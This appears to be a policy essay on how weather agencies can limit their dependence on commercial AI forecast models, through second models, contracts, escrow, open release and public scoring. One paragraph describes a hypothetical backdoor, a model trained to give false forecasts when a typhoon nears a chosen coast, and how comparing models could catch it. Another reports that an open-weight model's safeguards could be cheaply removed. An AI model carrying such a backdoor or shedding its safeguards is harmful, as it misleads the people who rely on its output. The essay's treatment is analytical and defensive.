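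The main drawback of pooling is that many countries may end up making the same mistakes. If 40 services all use one model and it misses a particular kind of storm, none of them has a different model to check it against. Building several different models on shared tools would reduce this risk, at some extra cost. Decisions also take longer when many governments have to agree, and the governments that contribute least may benefit as much as the rest.

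A public alternative is useful in an emergency only if a service already has it running. Permanent parallel running, in which forecasters receive a second model's output every day, works like insurance. It is worth paying for when:

yearly chance of losing the supplier × extra harm if that happens > yearly cost of the second model

Suppose a second AI model costs $100,000 a year in computing and staff time, and the main supplier has a 2 percent chance of withdrawing each year. The second model is worthwhile if a sudden withdrawal would do more than $5 million of harm, which a single badly forecast hurricane could easily exceed. By the same reasoning, a physics-based system costing $100 million a year would need to prevent $5 billion of harm. The risk of withdrawal is therefore a strong reason to run a second AI model but a weak reason to keep a supercomputer. The better reasons to keep the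 supercomputer are the analysis and the detailed local forecasts that AI models do not yet supply.

Forecasters may also stop looking at a model that is usually second-best. Regular exercises would help, such as having some forecasters work without the company's forecasts for a week each season. The results would directly measure how much forecasters depend on the company.

### Terms that bind the supplier

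Where no public model is good enough, an agency can try to secure its supply by contract. The contract should give the agency enough notice of a model's withdrawal to test a replacement, which for hurricane forecasts may take a full season. It could also require the supplier to keep each old version running for several months alongside the new one so that forecasters can compare them.

An agency that froze its model for a whole season would miss improvements such as Google's update a month before Hurricane Melissa. The supplier could run both the old and new versions, but this would double its computing for the forecast, and it would want payment for that and for the promise itself. National services could bargain for better terms by buying together, as the European network EUMETNET is considering. Even a good contract would be hard to enforce against a company that went bankrupt or came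 under an export ban.

Escrow would cover those cases. The company would deposit its weights, code and instructions with a neutral third party, which would release them to the agency if the company stopped supplying forecasts or broke agreed price limits. Storing the files costs almost nothing, but the deposit has to include the training code and every new version, because an old copy can lose accuracy after the next change in ECMWF's analysis. The agency would also need to rehearse running the model, and opening the deposit for a rehearsal would expose the secrets that escrow is meant to protect. A dispute over whether the company had stopped supplying forecasts could easily delay the release until after a hurricane had passed.

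Open release avoids these problems, since agencies can test and adapt the model long before they need it. The company objects that competitors get it too. A compromise would be to release each model when its successor goes into operation. Google came close to this in August 2026, when it published WeatherNext 2 about a month before launching WeatherNext 3. An agency could require such releases in a long-term contract. The company would still have its newest model to sell, and the agency would be guaranteed a copy only one version behind.

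Some governments might instead ask companies to share their own data in return for public data. This seems fair because companies train their models on observations that taxpayers funded. But a government that made this a condition of access to core data would break the WMO's policy. The condition would also burden small startups and poor countries' weather services, along with Google.

The exchange would be easier to attach to something still scarce. ECMWF already charges for delivering its full-resolution data in real time, so it could lower the price for companies that share useful observations or datasets. The WMO could offer similar terms to companies that want to join its forecasting network. A voluntary exchange would bring in less data than a compulsory one, and companies would probably offer what they least mind giving away. Google's free rainfall dataset suggests that such contributions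 can still be valuable.

### Independent scoring

None of these arrangements works well if only the company knows how good its model is. A public body could collect every supplier's forecasts as they arrive and score them all by the same rules. Jean and colleagues describe several steps towards this, including ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, an open competition for forecasts more than two weeks ahead. Daily scoring needs no new observations and little computing.

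The scoring rules would have to penalise late or missing forecasts, which the US National Hurricane Center's comparisons do not. If 5 percent of Google's two-day Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 had failed to arrive, and the scorers had filled each gap with the simple statistical baseline, Google's average error would have risen from 41.4 nautical miles to 48.9 (0.95 × 41.4 + 0.05 × 191.0), almost level with the official forecast's 49.2. This penalty is harsh, since forecasters would have used a better substitute, but it shows that a few missing forecasts can offset most of an advantage in accuracy.

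Scores can also mislead, because developers who know the rules will train their models to score well, and a rare local hazard may barely affect a global average. National services would therefore need to add their own tests, which requires local observations and people who understand them. Public scoring also cannot stop a developer from withdrawing a model, though an agency could use the scores to choose a substitute.

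### Security and foreign open weights

Open release has also drawn criticism in Washington. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese AI models with downloadable weights. In a joint report with the committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress's intelligence committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later required a $5 billion federal programme.

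The chairmen argue that models could be even harder to remove, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, which then behaves like the original without revealing where it came from. They also note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Their 12 recommendations include an American programme to develop open-weight models, a record of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

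The companies' evidence suggests a smaller problem than the comparison with Huawei implies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with the Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. Airbnb runs its versions of the models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. That would be a long time for a weather service to go without a model, but DoorDash could keep using its copy while it looked for another, because the developer could not switch it off.

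Huawei's Pangu-Weather is a useful test of how far the chairmen's argument applies to weather. Huawei published the model's weights for non-commercial use. Its only input is a public analysis, so it has no customer records to leak, and an agency can run it on a computer with no outside connection, which prevents it from sending data out. As with any download, the accompanying software could still contain malicious code, which is another reason to isolate the computer.

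A subtler attack would be to train a model to give false forecasts in chosen circumstances, such as when a typhoon approaches a particular coast. Ordinary testing might miss this, because the fault would appear only in those circumstances. There is no evidence that Huawei did this to Pangu-Weather. Forecasters would have a good chance of noticing, since they compare several models and would see one disagree with the rest. The danger would be much greater for a service that used only one model, wherever that model was developed.

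A general ban on Chinese models in sensitive infrastructure might cover Pangu-Weather, depending on its wording. American agencies would lose little, because NOAA and ECMWF both have newer models. In their letter to DoorDash, quoted by Eastern Mirror, the chairmen instead asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". For a weather model, those could be running it on an isolated computer, checking its code and having a second model from another source.

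Other governments could make the chairmen's argument about American companies. Larosa and colleagues worry about Europe's reliance on a few mostly non-European suppliers for much the same reasons. A European service that uses Google's closed forecasts is more exposed to a foreign government's decision than one that has downloaded Pangu-Weather, because an American export order could cut off Google's forecasts the same day.

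### How far the weather case applies elsewhere

Public agencies have been able to limit their dependence on AI weather companies partly because weather forecasting has unusual advantages. Agencies can soon check every forecast against the actual weather, the training data are free, agencies can afford to train a model, and an intergovernmental body already does so. The table compares these conditions with those for general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in three other public uses.

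| Condition | Weather | Government casework | Health | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes to score against | Within days, worldwide | Often disputed or never checked | Days to years later, and affected by treatment | Rare, secret or shaped by an opponent |
| Training data | Free and public | Case files mostly confidential | Confidential and split between hospitals | Largely classified |
| Cost of training a leading model | Within a large agency's budget | Far beyond it | Far beyond it, except for narrow tools | Affordable for a few states |
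| Shared public developer | ECMWF | Early projects only | None on ECMWF's scale | Allies limit what they share |

The speed and number of outcomes matter most when a supplier changes its model. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that makes a serious error in 1 percent of cases, and wants to know whether a new version has raised this to 1.5 percent. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change), the number of cases it must check for each version is about:

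n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.015, which gives about 7,700 cases per version. If a doctor needs ten minutes to review each case, checking both versions takes nearly 2,600 hours. A weather service gets thousands of station readings a day that nobody has to judge. It needs more readings than the formula gives, because errors at neighbouring stations tend to occur together, but the extra readings add almost nothing to its costs.

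People also act on AI advice in ways that change the outcome, whereas a forecast does not alter a hurricane's track. If a system warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and doctors prevent it, the warning may look like a false alarm. In a benefits office, staff may investigate only the claims that the system flags, and so never learn about the fraud it missed. Trials in which people make some decisions without the system can avoid this, but they are slow and raise ethical problems. In war, an opponent will change tactics to defeat a system that has worked before.

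Training costs differ even more. If a leading general-purpose model costs $500 million to train, that is about 600 times the estimate for Pangu-Weather. Few agencies could afford one such run, let alone another every time a company released a better model. Larosa and colleagues say the climate community should work with OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models. Its task is much harder than ECMWF's was with AIFS. ECMWF had spent decades building the archive and forecasting system that AI developers needed, while language model developers rely heavily on private data and on engineers whom public bodies struggle to hire.

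Open weights are a more realistic protection for these users, but general-purpose models, unlike weather models, can be used for cyberattacks. The House chairmen cite an American developer's finding that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and say that removing its safeguards would take only a few thousand dollars of computing. A government that required companies to publish their most capable general-purpose models could secure its own supply but also help attackers. Escrow is cumbersome for weather models but makes more sense for these, because it can protect a public user without giving everyone a copy.

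Many of the contractual protections carry over more easily. A hospital or tax office can ask for notice, fixed versions and a transition period, as European banks already must. It can also keep a second model running, since several companies sell general-purpose models and weaker open ones are free. But the substitute may behave differently in many small ways, and the user may take months to find out which of them matter because it can't quickly check the model's outputs against outcomes.

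The AI systems most similar to weather models are narrow prediction systems, such as those that forecast electricity demand or river levels. A grid operator learns within a day how much power its customers used, owns years of past readings and can train a model cheaply. It could follow the weather agencies' example almost unchanged by building its own model, keeping a company's model as a second opinion and scoring both every day. The European Commission's draft would leave most of these narrow systems outside the high-risk rules, so these precautions would be voluntary.
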